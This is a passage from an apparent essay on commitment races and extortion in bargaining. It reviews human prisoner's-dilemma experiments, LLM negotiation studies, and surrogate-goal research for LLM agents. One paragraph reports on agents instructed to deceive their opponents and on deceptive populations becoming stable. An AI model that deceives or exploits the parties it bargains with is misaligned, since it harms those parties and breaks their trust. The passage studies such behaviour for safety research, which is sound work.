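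The researchers tested six models: GPT-4.1, Haiku-4.5, two versions of LLaMA (Maverick and Scout) and two sizes of Qwen-3 (235B and 30B). The models did poorly on the unequal boards. Across the experiments, contracts the models negotiated themselves could improve cooperation more than ordinary trading did. This supports the claim that binding commitments help and extends it to players who have to work out the terms in conversation. But each model played only against a copy of itself, which probably made it easier to anticipate the other's offers. The researchers also supplied the enforcement. A player that couldn't make a payment it owed under the first type of contract scored zero. No player could commit to anything before the conversation began.

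None of these experiments lets players decide when to commit, which is the choice that matters most in a commitment race. Researchers could test this with the earlier game, in which two players dividing 10 can either look first or commit blindly to a demand of 8, and compare the share of clashes with the 36 per cent expected in its symmetric equilibrium. They could then let players withdraw a demand or make it conditional on the other's. If players still rushed to commit, Kokotajlo's worry would look justified. If they waited, or if the clashes mostly disappeared, the danger would come more from rigid commitments than from the ability to commit.

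### Whether people give in to a committed aggressor

A player gains by threatening Harm only if victims give in more than 20 per cent of the time when both players would otherwise Rest, or more than 80 per cent when they would otherwise cooperate. Schelling's account of bargaining suggests that victims will give in once they see that the other side can't back down. Yudkowsky and others hope that players will refuse, and that aggressors will expect this. Kidnapping records don't settle the matter, because governments differ in many ways besides their policies. In a laboratory, researchers can fix the aggressor's strategy and see how people respond.

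#### Extortion by computer

William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a type of strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that works like a mild form of extortion. A player who uses it cooperates with a probability that depends only on what happened in the previous round. The player can choose these probabilities so that the other player earns more by cooperating, but most of the gain goes to the extortioner. In a generous version, the player who uses the strategy bears most of any shortfall from full cooperation.

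In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg play 60 rounds against a computer. The students didn't know that their opponent was a computer or how long the game would last. In each round, each player got 30 cents if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 cents and the cooperator got nothing.

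The strongly extortionate program starts by defecting and always defects after the student defects. It cooperates 69 per cent of the time after a round in which both cooperated, and 54 per cent of the time after a round in which it defected and the student cooperated. Over many rounds, a student who always cooperates gets about 19 cents a round and the program gets 37. If the student always defects, both get 10. Giving in therefore earns the student an extra 9 cents a round, much as giving in to Harm benefits player 2.

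The table shows the average number of cents per round, with the program's payoff first. The predictions assume that the student always cooperates.

| Program | Students | Predicted payoffs | Actual payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | 37, 19 | 19.2, 12.8 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | 33, 25 | 20.8, 16.5 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 30, 30 | 23.5, 26.0 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | 30, 30 | 23.7, 28.0 |

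The extortionate programs earned more than the students they faced but less than the generous programs. Students cooperated 34 per cent of the time against extortion and 68 per cent against generosity. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion didn't cooperate at all, compared with one student in 30 facing generosity.

When students facing strong extortion cooperated ten percentage points less often, they lost 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9. Hilbe and colleagues think that students accepted this loss because they objected to the unfairness, and more than half of the students said that equality had affected their decisions. The researchers doubt that the students simply failed to learn what earned them the most, since the generous programs were just as complicated and students learned to cooperate with them. But students who started by defecting could learn more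 easily from a generous program, because it sometimes cooperated after both had defected, which the strongly extortionate program never did.

#### When extortion works

Two years later, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found conditions in which people do give in. They used the strong versions of both programs and the same game, but replaced every 10 cents with one point. Their 256 students played either 60 or 500 rounds, and only half knew they faced a computer. Each combination of program, length and knowledge had 32 students.

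| | Students didn't know it was a computer | Students knew it was a computer |
|---|---|---|
| **60 rounds** | Generosity earned more | No clear difference |
| **500 rounds** | Generosity earned more, by a wider margin | Extortion earned more: 2.94 points a round, against 2.26 |

In the long games where students knew they were playing a computer, they cooperated with the extortionate program 56 per cent of the time in the first hundred rounds and 76 per cent in the last hundred. In the last 60 rounds, the program averaged 3.13 points a round, slightly more than constant mutual cooperation would have given it.

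This result required both time and the knowledge that the opponent was a computer. Students who played 500 rounds without that knowledge kept resisting. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect less fairness from a machine. Alternatively, people may resist a human opponent because they hope to change that person's behaviour, and have less hope of changing a computer's. Resistance can't change a visible, irrevocable commitment either, so if this second explanation is right, the study is evidence against expecting victims to refuse a known commitment. However, the researchers leave open whether people respond in the same way to a computer and to a person with a fixed strategy.

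Human extortioners can also succeed if they are in a strong position. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, found that when one player had more power than the others, some of the stronger players learned to make others cooperate without cooperating as much themselves, and gained substantially by it. In the experiment behind *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, the player who finished ahead received a bonus. Partners sometimes refused to cooperate, but gave in when the extortioners wouldn't change their behaviour. The bonus works rather like the bet in Schelling's example, since it gives the aggressor more to lose by backing down.

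These experiments are an imperfect guide to binding threats because the players met repeatedly, so a victim could hope to make the extortioner play more fairly in later rounds. Milinski points out in *Extortion a prosocial strategy* that disciplining an unfair player may bring later benefits in a repeated game, but not in a single round of the ultimatum game. Many people turn down low offers there anyway, so the hope of changing the other player's behavior can't be their only reason for refusing.

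The stakes were also small, and the extortionate programs had no action like Harm. The worst they could do to a student who always defected was to defect too, which left both with 10 cents. The experiments therefore tested something like a demand for most of the gains from cooperation, with Rest as the fallback. They give little evidence about how people respond to someone who can make them worse off than if the two had never met.

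#### How artificial agents respond

Language models also turn down unfair offers, but their principals may be able to change this with an instruction. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises several studies of the ultimatum game in which models rejected low offers unless told to act as purely rational maximisers. The results vary with the model and the wording of the instructions. A model's refusal may therefore be a policy that its principal chooses in advance. That could make it more credible than a person's anger, provided aggressors can see the instructions.

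Some agents learn to protect themselves without any concern for fairness. When the agents in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* faced a partner that always proposed to defect, they declined to commit and defected too, which gave them a payoff of −2 instead of −3. But they would readily commit to a plan in which they defected and the partner cooperated. The paper describes the refusal as robustness to malicious agents, although a partner that always defects is easy to resist. It makes no threat, and defecting is the best reply to it, so the agents lost nothing by refusing.

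In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, agents instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. Agents instructed not to exploit anyone had moderate losses when they faced the others. The researchers then simulated populations in which agents with higher payoffs became more common. In the coin game, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over from every starting point. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative population and a deceptive one were both stable, and which one emerged depended on the starting mix. The agents' ability to read each other's programs therefore did not guarantee that cooperation would win.

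Research on explicit threats against language models has begun with surrogate goals. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) checks its method with test cases that include threats to do something pointless, such as folding money into paper aeroplanes. An agent with a working surrogate goal should take threats against that goal seriously, but it shouldn't respond the same way to every pointless act. Otherwise, anyone could extort it by threatening to waste their own money. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test instead whether models recognise safe improvements and avoid ruling them out.

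The most informative experiment on giving in would use the Harm game, played once, with real money and a threat that the aggressor can't withdraw. Researchers would record how often victims give in and compare the result with the thresholds of 20 and 80 per cent. They would also need a second version in which victims can publicly bind themselves to refuse before the aggressor chooses. If aggressors then stop making threats, refusal policies work as their supporters hope. If aggressors threaten anyway, or hurry to commit before they learn the victim's policy, refusal mainly adds to the damage.
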